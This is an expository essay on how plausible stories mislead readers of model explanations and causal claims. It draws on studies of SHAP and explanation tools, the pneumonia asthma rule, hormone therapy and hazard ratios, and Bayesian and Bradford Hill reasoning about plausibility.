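In the experiment, each question had two correct answers, two that were plausible but wrong, and one that was wrong without being tempting. One of the plausible wrong answers matched whatever stood out most in the chart, and the other matched a common belief about income. For example, one question asked what the model had predicted for a certain person, and a tempting wrong answer was a low income because the person had never married. The percentages below combine the reported accuracy of each group with its counts of each type of answer:

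| | Average time (minutes) | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Wrong and not tempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| Additive model, charts | 3.9 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP, charts | 4.6 | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Additive model, dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| SHAP, dashboard | 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Choosing at random | | 40% | 40% | 20% |

People with fixed charts spent about a fifth of the time the first group did, and their accuracy was 15 to 17 percentage points lower. (The paper's abstract gives this as "17% less accurate".) The dashboards took more mental effort and did not help. The paper does not point out that all four groups with tools scored barely above chance.

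Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools encourage people to settle for an answer that seems good enough. This fits the results for the additive model, whose users picked plausible wrong answers more often than the group without a tool. It fits the SHAP results less well, because those users' answers were spread across the three types much as random choices would be. They might have been guessing because they did not understand the charts. Participants' comments give the paper's reading some support. Some felt that their charts agreed with common sense, and one dashboard user could answer the questions from common sense "even without looking at feature importance".

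People without a tool took longer partly because the experiment required them to find and write code to get any explanation of the model. That extra work may also be why they did better. They read more documentation and were less confident in their answers, and across all the groups, the people with the most accurate answers tended to be less confident and more suspicious of errors. The experiment can't show whether removing the charts helped, or whether people with charts would do just as well if they also had to write some code.

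### Novices and experts on the Titanic

Expertise may not protect people from plausible stories. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore the Titanic data with SHAP, then asked each ten questions. Novices answered 80.9% correctly and experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Nobody in the study was over 30, and the researchers classed people as experts mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge.

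The two groups differed more clearly in how they arrived at their explanations. Novices started from the charts and made up reasons to fit them. One found it "kind of obvious" that passengers with the most expensive tickets survived most often, probably because they were in safer surroundings with more boats for emergencies. The guess about boats is close to one of the causes Hall considers likely, but SHAP had shown only how class affected the model's predictions. Experts used the charts to check what they already expected. Many stopped looking at them once they felt they understood enough, and then relied on their first impressions.

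Several experts also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two told these apart correctly. In the 2020 survey, people made the opposite mistake of doubting a model because of a false explanation. In both studies, people noticed that something was odd but couldn't tell where it came from.

### When an explanation contradicts a belief

People who judge explanations by what they already believe may also reject good predictions. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors assess whether each newly unemployed person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. A model rated the risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep the rating or change it. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the score behind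 it. At three others, chosen at random, 79 counsellors also saw the six factors that SHAP ranked as most important.

The researchers inferred what the counsellors believed, rather than asking them, from how those who saw no explanations changed the model's ratings. These counsellors tended to lower the risk rating for people with a college education, whereas the model tended to rate them as higher risk. The researchers then compared decisions with later outcomes in 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk.

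Counsellors who saw SHAP's list of factors were less accurate than those who didn't, by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not on the list and about 14 points when it was. Most of the extra loss in accuracy came from cases in which they overruled the model. Seeing college education listed as a reason for high risk apparently drew their attention to the one factor on which they disagreed with the model, and away from the others.

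The counsellors may well have been right that a degree helps people find work. But the model made predictions about people who had already registered as unemployed, and graduates in that group could differ from other graduates. They might come from a shrinking profession, for example, or be looking for jobs that seldom come up. College education could then predict long unemployment in this group without causing it, and a true belief about causes would be a poor reason to overrule the prediction. Readers of a learned tree make the reverse mistake when they assume that a good predictor is a cause.

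Only six job centres took part, so differences between centres could explain some of the gap. Inferred beliefs are also less certain than stated ones. Wan and colleagues accept that in other settings people may have useful information that the model lacks, in which case overruling it could improve decisions.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can understand a true explanation and still draw conclusions from it that do not follow. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a disease. The model was either a small decision tree or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could check against it and one that they could not,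 for which the right response was "cannot infer from the explanation".

The explanations that people understood best also misled them most. One mapped how the prediction for a patient changed as two measurements varied. Participants correctly judged 85% of the statements that could be checked against the map, but well under 40% of participants recognised that it could not show how important the two measurements were. Across all eight statements, the average participant chose "cannot infer" about twice, although it was the correct answer to four. For some types of explanation, participants who wrongly drew an inference were also significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

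Participants understood the explanations of the two models about equally well, but they were less likely to recognise what the explanations left out when the model was a decision tree. They also tended to assume that the variable in the tree's first question was the most important, which does not follow from its position. Li and colleagues made a similar assumption about age in their census tree.

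Two years later, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tried to correct such misreadings. They first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants rarely noticed when an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, and answered anyway by making assumptions. Some thought that an applicant should increase a variable if it had lowered the applicant's score.

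Giving participants more explanations did not reliably help. One participant judged which variables mattered most from a set of curves that could not show this. When a chart of importance scores seemed to agree, the participant took it as confirmation that the curves were a good way to judge importance.

The researchers then built a chatbot and tested it on 316 people. In one version, when somebody asked a question that the explanation could not answer, the chatbot told them so and explained why. In the full version it also supplied an explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised as unanswerable:

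| Type of explanation | Explanation alone | Chatbot that explained the limits | Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores for one applicant | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves showing how the score changes with one variable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also raised people's accuracy on answerable questions (from 67.6% to 80.4% for importance scores), so they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. This training therefore seems to work, at least for a few minutes afterward. But all the questions were about the model. Someone who answered every one correctly would know how the bank's score responds to an applicant's number of loans, but would still not know whether having fewer loans makes people more likely to repay them.

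### Language models that write the story

In all these experiments except the last, people had to supply the stories themselves. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now write them. Xuan and colleagues limited their model to interpreting questions and wording replies. Ordinary programs calculated the explanations, and a prepared file listed the conclusions that each type of explanation could not support. A language model without these restrictions can offer a cause even when there is no evidence for it.

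Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, examined 14,922 explanations written by three small language models. The data came from phones, wearable devices and questionnaires in three studies of American college students. The researchers picked days on which a student's sleep, activity or mood differed from that student's recent pattern, and asked the language models to explain why. They then scored each explanation for epistemic overreach, their term for implying more than the evidence can justify. An explanation that overreaches may still be true. For example, a student who slept badly may have been under stress, but a record of sleep and phone use doesn't show it.

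The language models usually described the unusual day correctly, then added a cause such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal that the data did not support. This happened in all three data sets and with all three models, though to varying extents. Supplying more data about the student did not reliably reduce it, possibly because extra measurements of sleep or movement do not record why the student's behaviour changed and give the model more details to use in an unsupported explanation.

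Instructions helped more. In half of the comparison, the researchers told the language models to stay within the data, acknowledge missing information, and separate what the data showed from what they inferred. This reduced overreach but did not eliminate it, and the size of the reduction depended on the model. Larger language models might follow such instructions better. The audit concerned records of students' lives, so it gives only indirect evidence about how language models would describe a decision tree or a SHAP chart.

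The same standard can be applied to explanations that people write. For the first split in the census tree, an explanation limited to the data would be that people under 30 were less likely than older people to have high incomes in 1994. Li and colleagues' appeal to inexperience goes beyond the data, so Zhu and colleagues would presumably count it as overreach if a language model had written it.

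## Asthma and hormone therapy: a surprising pattern and a plausible one in medicine

Medical researchers can sometimes test a plausible explanation in a randomised trial, which is impossible for survival on the Titanic. One such trial contradicted the belief that hormone therapy protects women from heart disease. In a pneumonia project a few years earlier, the misleading pattern looked so odd that researchers became suspicious without a trial.

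### The asthma rule

The pneumonia project, begun in the mid-1990s, aimed to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

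The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one data set, they assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor in 86% of comparisons, versus 77% for logistic regression. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not see what other patterns of the same kind the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also receive intensive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

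Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They used a generalised additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of variables. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the original project. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

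### A correct prediction that misleads doctors

Suppose, with invented figures, that these are the death rates for pneumonia:

| | Under the hospital's usual care | If treated at home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 6% | 25% |
| Other patients | 11% | 14% |

A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict death rates of 6% and 11%, and it would also do well on new patients who received the usual care. But if the hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would send asthmatic patients home first, and their death rate would rise from 6% to 25%. If almost no asthmatic patients had stayed at home before, the hospital could not have learned this from its records, because they would lack the overlap needed to compare asthmatic patients who stayed at home with those who received the usual care.

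Intensive care is a mediator, not a confounder. If it explains the pattern, asthma did lower the risk of death in those hospitals, because it prompted doctors to provide better care. But a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the effect of admission on a patient with asthma, not the effect of asthma, so even a correct causal reading of the rule would mislead that doctor.

The intensive care explanation is plausible, but these data do not prove it, because the 46 variables that Caruana and colleagues used do not include the care each patient received. Asthmatic patients might also have gone to hospital sooner, while their pneumonia was still mild, in which case treating them at home would be less dangerous than the example suggests.

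Patterns that agreed with medical knowledge received less scrutiny. The model gave cancer patients a higher risk, and Caruana and colleagues suggested several reasons why cancer would raise it. If doctors treated patients with terminal cancer less aggressively, some of the extra risk would come from that decision, but a reader would have no reason to suspect this from the curve. In *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana argued that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. This precaution is sensible, but it works best for errors that experts find strange.

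### Why doctors expected hormones to protect the heart

Women have less coronary heart disease than men of the same age, but the gap closes after menopause, when oestrogen levels fall. *High Level of Plasma Estradiol as a New Predictor* explains that this pattern led researchers to suspect that oestrogen protects the heart, and that animal studies supported the idea. Oestrogen might do this by improving the balance of fats in women's blood, as it did in the PEPI trial, although *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* points out that the trial was not designed to measure heart disease.

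Observational studies seemed to confirm the benefit, and prescriptions rose. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives pooled risk ratios of 0.70 for oestrogen alone (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75) and 0.66 for oestrogen with progestin (0.53 to 0.84), which would mean about a third less heart disease among users.

The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen with progestin or to a placebo. After an average of 5.2 years, the hazard ratio for heart disease, which is the hormone group's rate divided by the placebo group's, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). The trial's report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women*, puts the difference at 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. A later analysis gave hazard ratios of 1.24 overall and 1.81 for the first year. The interval from the observational studies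 ends at 0.84 and the trial's begins at 1.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Other trials also found no protection. HERS, a trial in women who already had heart disease, reported its results while the larger trial was still running. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* gives the HERS hazard ratio as 0.99 overall (0.80 to 1.22) and 1.52 in the first year. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes* combined ten trials with 38,908 participants and found no effect on coronary events.

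### Three accounts of the gap

One explanation is that the women who took hormones were healthier to begin with. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* says that users were "most probably" less likely to smoke, more likely to exercise and less likely to come from lower social classes. Differences like these could produce a large error. Suppose that hormones have no effect, that 2% of women with healthy habits and 6% of other women develop heart disease, and that 70% of users but only 40% of non-users have healthy habits. Then

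users: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%
non-users: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.4%

and the risk ratio is 3.2 / 4.4 = 0.73, close to the pooled estimates.

*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) proposed a different explanation. The researchers reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit, as if it were a sequence of trials. In each trial they compared women who had just started taking oestrogen with progestin with eligible women who had not, whatever either group did later. A second analysis adjusted for whether women later started or stopped the hormones.

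| Hazard ratio for heart disease (95% interval) | Started hormones or not | Adjusted for adherence |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Other women | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

The overall protection had almost disappeared, and there were signs of harm in the first two years, as in the randomised trial. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could explain most of the remaining disagreement between the two studies. Hernán has also written that counting women who were already taking hormones was a key reason for the original error. A woman who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones might never be counted as a user in such a study.

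This is evidence that health habits aren't the whole explanation, because changing who counts as a user does not make users and non-users equally wealthy or active. It isn't decisive, since women who take a drug for years may be more careful about their health than women who have just started. Some of Hernán's co-authors published critical commentaries on their own paper.

The timing explanation also does not show that hormones protect women who start early. For the Women's Health Initiative's separate trial of oestrogen alone, *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports a hazard ratio of 0.63 for women in their fifties, but the interval of 0.36 to 1.08 includes no effect. For oestrogen with progestin, I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) reports a re-analysis that found no reduction in heart disease during the first three to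 six years, even among women who started close to menopause.

*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a third source of error, immortal time bias. In a study of 9,704 women aged 65 or over, hormone users had a 31% lower death rate. But the researchers updated their records of hormone use 3.5 years into the study and counted women who had started by then as users from the beginning. Those women had to survive the first 3.5 years to be counted this way. The apparent benefit was largest, at 45%, for women who had used hormones for more than ten years, who had to survive that long to qualify. The study measured deaths from any cause, so it doesn't show how much the same error contributed to the results for heart disease.

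All three errors would have made hormones look more protective. Doctors already expected hormones to be protective, so an exaggerated effect would not have alerted them to confounding. In the example of healthy habits, swapping the two groups' shares would have given a risk ratio of 4.4 / 3.2 = 1.38. Researchers who saw hormones apparently raising the risk by 38% would probably have asked how else users differed from non-users, just as the pneumonia researchers asked about asthma.

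Researchers ran trials even though the protective effect seemed plausible, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have found the error if the effect had seemed unlikely. But before the results came in, many women took hormones partly for a benefit that the main trials did not find.

### Hazard ratios and the people who remain

The hazard in a given year is the share of people who have the event that year, among those who had not had it before the year began. The hazard ratio is the treated group's hazard divided by the untreated group's. In the Women's Health Initiative, this ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to 0.70 after six years, which could suggest that hormones harm women at first and protect them later.

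Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, credit a 2010 commentary by Hernán with explaining why this reading is unsafe. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable at the start, but each later hazard ratio compares only the people who have not yet had the event.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 women in each group. Half of each group are susceptible to heart disease, and the other half never develop it. Each year, 40% of the susceptible women who don't yet have it develop it without treatment, and 80% do with treatment. The treatment therefore doubles the risk for every susceptible woman in every year.

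| Year | Untreated | Treated | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 2.00 |
| 2 | 120 of 800 (15%) | 80 of 600 (13.3%) | 0.89 |
| 3 | 72 of 680 (10.6%) | 16 of 520 (3.1%) | 0.29 |

The treatment appears to become protective in the second year because it has already harmed most of the women it could harm. By then, 37.5% of the remaining untreated women are susceptible, compared with 16.7% of the remaining treated women. Remaining free of heart disease is a collider because both treatment and susceptibility affect it.

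Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, recommend comparing the share of each original group that has avoided the event by a given date. In the example, 49.6% of treated women and 39.2% of untreated women have developed heart disease after three years, which makes the harm obvious. The Titanic's records allow the same kind of comparison because they count everyone on board at the start.

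Dumas and Stensrud also show why a hazard ratio gives little information about the size of a benefit. In an invented cancer trial, treatment halves the hazard both for patients with other illnesses and for those without. It raises five-year survival without recurrence by 14.9 percentage points in the first group but only 5.8 in the second, whose risk was already lower.

But survivor selection probably does not explain much of the change in the hormone trial. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials of the same size in which hormones always raised the hazard by 81% and a hidden trait made some women 25 times more likely to develop heart disease. Of 6,000 simulated trials, only one had an overall hazard ratio as low as the real trial's 1.24, and none had a final figure as low as 0.70. Only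 335 of the 16,608 women in the real trial (about 2%) developed heart disease, compared with 44% in the example above, so the women who remained were nearly the same as those who had started.

Abrahamowicz and colleagues point instead to the 42% of women in the hormone group who stopped taking the pills. That can't be the whole explanation either, because an analysis of only the women who kept to their treatment gave 1.50 (1.14 to 1.97), still below the first-year figure. The harm may really fade with time. Chance could also have contributed, since the interval around 0.70 is 0.42 to 1.14.

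### Proxies and explanations in clinical models

Newer clinical models use far more variables than the pneumonia project did, so proxies have more chances to appear. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on American medical records to predict who would have a heart attack within three years. SHAP ranked an assessment of the patient's risk of falling among the top predictors. The assessment does not itself cause heart attacks, and Grout and colleagues suggest that it may have been a proxy for old age and frailty. The records already included each patient's age, so frailty seems more likely.

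They also used clinicians' knowledge to find a real fault. Blood pressure drugs were among the model's main predictors of a future high blood pressure diagnosis, which suggested some patients already had the condition. Removing those patients slightly reduced the model's measured accuracy, because they had been easy to classify.

Grout and colleagues changed and retrained their models until a clinician was satisfied with the list of important predictors. They then reported that the models had learned features known to be associated with each disease. This agreement is weak evidence that the models had found the right patterns, because the researchers had chosen which models to keep partly based on the clinician's approval.

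Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that explanations of learned models describe patterns in data and are a poor way to judge whether a model is sound. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients, so they knew what caused kidney disease, and trained a model that predicted it well. SHAP ranked an insulin prescription as the most important predictor, although insulin had no effect on the disease. The prescription was a proxy for diabetes, which the data did not record. Smoking, a true cause, ranked last because it caused the disease by raising blood pressure, and the model already had information about high blood pressure.

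In the simulation, age raised the risk of kidney disease, but the model predicted a lower risk for older patients. The data covered only people in hospital, and both old age and kidney disease could put someone there. Hospital admission was therefore a collider, and the model had correctly learned the link that selecting on it created. A doctor who "corrected" the age curve would have made the predictions worse for hospital patients. In the pneumonia project, changing the weight on asthma made sense because the hospital planned to use the predictions to decide who received care.

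In *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, Komatsu (2026) says that researchers who use machine learning to look for new hypotheses should check that a pattern is reproducible and that its interpretation fits existing biological knowledge. Komatsu also warns that SHAP values do not imply causation and that hypotheses need testing on independent data. This is a reasonable way to choose what to study next. But the link between hormone therapy and less heart disease would have met the requirements for both reproducibility and biological fit, since it appeared in many observational studies and fitted the biology of the time.

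## When agreement with common knowledge counts as evidence

The supposed benefit of hormone therapy agreed with what doctors believed and the asthma rule contradicted it, yet neither pattern was a safe guide to treatment. Agreement must be worth something, though, or nobody could learn anything from a result that fits. To see how much, it helps to write out the argument behind Li and colleagues' approval of the census tree's split on schooling:

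1. The split agrees with what we know about why some people earn more.
2. A tree that had found the causes of income would agree with what we know.
3. So the tree has probably found a cause.

A tree's agreement with common knowledge doesn't by itself show that the tree has found the causes. We expect a wet street after rain, but also after the street-cleaning lorry has passed, so how strongly a wet street suggests rain depends on how often the lorry comes. The argument needs a further premise, that a tree that had *not* found the causes would probably disagree with common knowledge.

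### How far the split should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that schooling raises income, so the odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. If schooling does raise income, a tree grown from census data will split on it with a probability of, say, 0.95. If graduates earn more only because they are abler or come from richer families, the probability is still about 0.90, because the same gap in income appears in the file. Then

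2.33 × 0.95 / 0.90 = 2.46,

which is a probability of 71%. The reader has gained one percentage point.

Suppose instead that the evidence comes from a design that separates schooling from ability and family, such as a comparison based on birth dates. It shows higher earnings with a probability of 0.8 if schooling raises income and 0.1 if it doesn't. The odds become 2.33 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 18.7, a probability of 95%. This study is much better evidence than the tree because it would seldom give the expected result if the claim were false, even though it is also less likely to give that result if the claim is true.

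| Belief beforehand | After the tree's split | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 67% |
| 50% | 51% | 89% |
| 70% | 71% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

Seeing the tree leaves a sceptic at 20% and a believer at 90% almost as far apart as they were before, but the study brings them much closer together.

The 0.90 is only a guess. Someone who thinks confounding alone would produce the split half the time should raise their confidence from 70% to 82%. These estimates differ over how strong the confounding is, and the tree contains no information about that.

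The split on schooling is also poor evidence that the algorithm can find causes, because the ordinary tree, grown only to predict income, made the same split.

### Using the same knowledge twice

A reader may also count the same belief twice as evidence. Suppose someone is 70% sure that schooling raises income because everybody says so, then treats the tree's agreement as a second, equally strong reason. Their odds go from 2.33 to 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, and their belief rises to 84%, although the only evidence is still the original opinion.

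The same thing happens less visibly when analysts prepare data. If they include only columns that people already connect with income, whichever column the algorithm picks will agree with common knowledge. The probability of agreement is 1 whether or not that column is a cause, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence of causation. Li and colleagues came close to this when they recoded the census columns to make the causes easier to understand.

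Repeated attempts weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a tree that has found causes looks sensible with probability 0.8, and one that hasn't looks sensible with probability 0.4. If the starting probability that a tree has found causes is 70%, seeing one sensible tree raises it to 82%. Now suppose the analyst tries up to five versions, changing the columns or cut-offs each time, and stops at the first that looks sensible. If the versions are independent, the chance of getting a sensible tree is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 for trees that have found causes and 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92 for trees that haven't. The 70% then rises only to 72%. A reader who sees only the final tree cannot tell which calculation applies.

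The epidemiologist David Savitz (2021), in *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, proposes a way to avoid counting knowledge twice. Researchers should use all the biology they know when designing a study, to decide which doses, time periods, confounders and vulnerable groups to examine. The study's validity then depends only on how free it is from bias and random error. It gets "no validity bonus" if laboratory research agrees with it, and no penalty if such research is missing. The laboratory evidence contributes separately to the overall judgement, which is how the International Agency for Research on Cancer treats it.

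Savitz discusses a group of studies, one of them his own, that linked electromagnetic fields from power lines to cancer. Physicists and engineers objected that the findings had to be wrong because they contradicted established physics. Savitz replies that if the findings were wrong, the error came from how the studies selected people or measured exposure, not from physics. He is right, but the physicists also had a point, because strong earlier evidence against an effect makes it less likely to be real and so gives good reason to suspect an undiscovered fault in a study that finds it.

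### The case for judging by plausibility

Causal inference requires background knowledge, as the dating app example showed. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, recommend drawing the assumed causes and effects as a diagram. The diagram still depends on what the researchers believe, but other people can see each assumption and dispute it.

Implausible results also expose real errors, as the asthma rule did. If a strange tree would have counted against the method, then by Bayes' rule a sensible one must count at least a little in its favour. In the example, a tree with no split on schooling would have lowered the reader's belief from 70% to 54%, because the likelihood ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.10. But that outcome had a probability of only 6.5%, so seeing the expected split could raise the belief only slightly. Checking for implausible results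 is therefore worthwhile, but finding none is weak evidence for the method.

Some researchers who evaluate explanations go further and require explanations to be plausible. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to measure the quality of explanations, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Twelve of the groups concern plausibility, one of the seven properties they want an explanation to have. They include it for the practical reason that an explanation has to make sense to the people who receive it.

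Dembinsky and colleagues put faithfulness to the model first, and write that plausibility and brevity help understanding but "do not assess whether an explanation is actually reliable". They also warn of circularity. Some methods search for the most plausible explanation they can produce, so a high plausibility score mainly shows that the search worked.

### Bradford Hill on plausibility and coherence

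Medicine has an older version of this dispute. In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture given in January 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when doctors may conclude that an association is causal. He listed nine things to consider: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, whether more exposure brings more disease, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy.

Hill mostly expressed reservations about plausibility, though people often cite his list as a set of criteria that includes it. He thought it helpful for a suspected cause to make biological sense, but called this "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand" because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. When Percivall Pott noticed in the eighteenth century that chimney sweeps got scrotal cancer unusually often, no biological knowledge supported or refuted the link. A nineteenth-century essayist,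 collecting absurd uses of statistics, thought it ridiculous that a passenger on an emigrant ship might blame his typhus on the vermin there, but body lice do spread typhus.

Hill's strongest example had no known mechanism. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when one such death was expected from national rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when fewer than one was expected. Deaths from all other causes were close to the expected number, and the excess cancer deaths were all among men who worked in the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before Hill's lecture animal experiments had not supported the link. Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave industrial hazard. It is hard to disagree, because the pattern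 was so specific that few other explanations could have produced it.

Coherence requires less, only that a causal interpretation not seriously conflict with generally known facts. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer met this requirement, because both had risen over the previous generation and both were more common in men. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* distinguishes plausibility from coherence by asking whether you could imagine a mechanism that would have produced the results, and whether the results would fit if the established theory were correct. It also repeats a caution from the epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland that the knowledge a result conflicts with may itself be wrong.

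The census tree's split on schooling easily passes both tests, but so would a split produced by ability alone. Neither test addresses how likely the result would be without the supposed cause, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Hill did address this when he closed the list by asking whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us" that is equally likely or more so. He added that none of the nine considerations was indispensable or could settle whether a link was causal.

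Later writers have mostly strengthened Hill's reservation. Shimonovich and colleagues note that judgements of plausibility may reflect investigators' beliefs as well as the evidence. They found coherence of limited use, partly because it is hard to distinguish from plausibility. In *Turtles all the way down*, Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) observe that many researchers describe a possible biological mechanism at length, assuming that having one somehow reflects the quality of their work. Proposing a mechanism after seeing the result doesn't remove bias from the comparison.

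### Objections from research on explanations

The critics in machine learning start from a different problem: a plausible explanation may not describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who used the system would make better decisions, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations. Yet the highlighted words would have had no part in producing any answer. So even if a test showed that plausible explanations help people, the explanations could still be false.

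Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, describe the opposite error. If a model relies on something that no person would use, a faithful explanation of it will look wrong and score poorly on a measure based on plausibility, even though the fault is in the model. They demonstrated this with a simple model that recognises handwritten digits, measuring how often the most important pixel, according to the explanation, lay within a box drawn around the digit. They then changed the model so that a pixel in the top left corner added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The model's choices stayed the same, with an accuracy of 79.51%, but the agreement measure fell from 100% to 0%.

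The demonstration shows that an explanation can stop matching human expectations while everything a user would notice about the model stays the same. The explanation is faithful to the model's scores but not to its choice of digit, and one could object that it is odd to call a pixel the most important when it raises all ten scores equally and so never affects that choice.

The gap between the model and the world is a more serious problem for a causal reading. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that explanation tools describe how a model handles its inputs, but that words such as "reason" and "decision factor" encourage people to take these descriptions as accounts of why things happen. If a tool lists age as important in a loan decision, age might affect creditworthiness, stand in for something else or reflect past bias in lending. People tend to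 choose the interpretation they already favour, which Afroogh and colleagues identify as confirmation bias.

Age might even be important to the model without having any link to repayment. Afroogh and colleagues call such a column a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from another column. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's questionnaire measures carelessness with money, but its score also rises by one point for every ten years of age. Two applicants aged 30 and 60 whose true carelessness is 5 would score 8 and 11. A good model subtracts a tenth of the applicant's age and gets 5 for both. Age lowers the risk the model calculates, even though older applicants default as often as younger ones. A reader who believes older people manage money better would find this sensible. A tree could learn the same pattern, since among applicants with the same score, the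 younger ones are more careless.

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that lists of important variables are at best "hypothesis-generating hints", and that a causal claim needs evidence about what would happen if someone changed the variable. They mainly address explanations that a separate tool produces for a complex model, but the same limit applies to a small decision tree that makes its own predictions.

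### Findings that sound obvious either way

All of this assumes that people know what they expected. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld gave a reason to doubt it, in a review of *The American Soldier*. This was a study led by Samuel Stouffer, whose team, according to UT Press' *Samuel Stouffer and the GI Survey*, questioned more than half a million American soldiers during the Second World War. Lazarsfeld began with a list of the study's findings. Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, reproduces three of them:

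- Better educated men had more psychoneurotic symptoms than less educated men.
- Men from the countryside were usually in better spirits than men from cities.
- Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

Lazarsfeld gave a reason for each finding: intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street, country people are used to hardship, and Southerners are used to hot weather. He asked why anyone would spend so much money to establish such obvious things. He then revealed that the findings were false. Less educated soldiers had more symptoms, for example, and Southerners coped with the climate no better than Northerners. Lazarsfeld wrote that if he had listed the real results first, readers would have called those obvious too.

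If readers would find a statement obvious with probability 0.9 whether it or its opposite is true, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so their feeling that it is obvious is no evidence about whether it is true. The 0.9 is only an illustration, because Lazarsfeld was making a point to readers and didn't measure how many of them the list deceived. Some statements also wouldn't seem obvious if reversed. For example, few people would accept that teenagers out-earn their parents.

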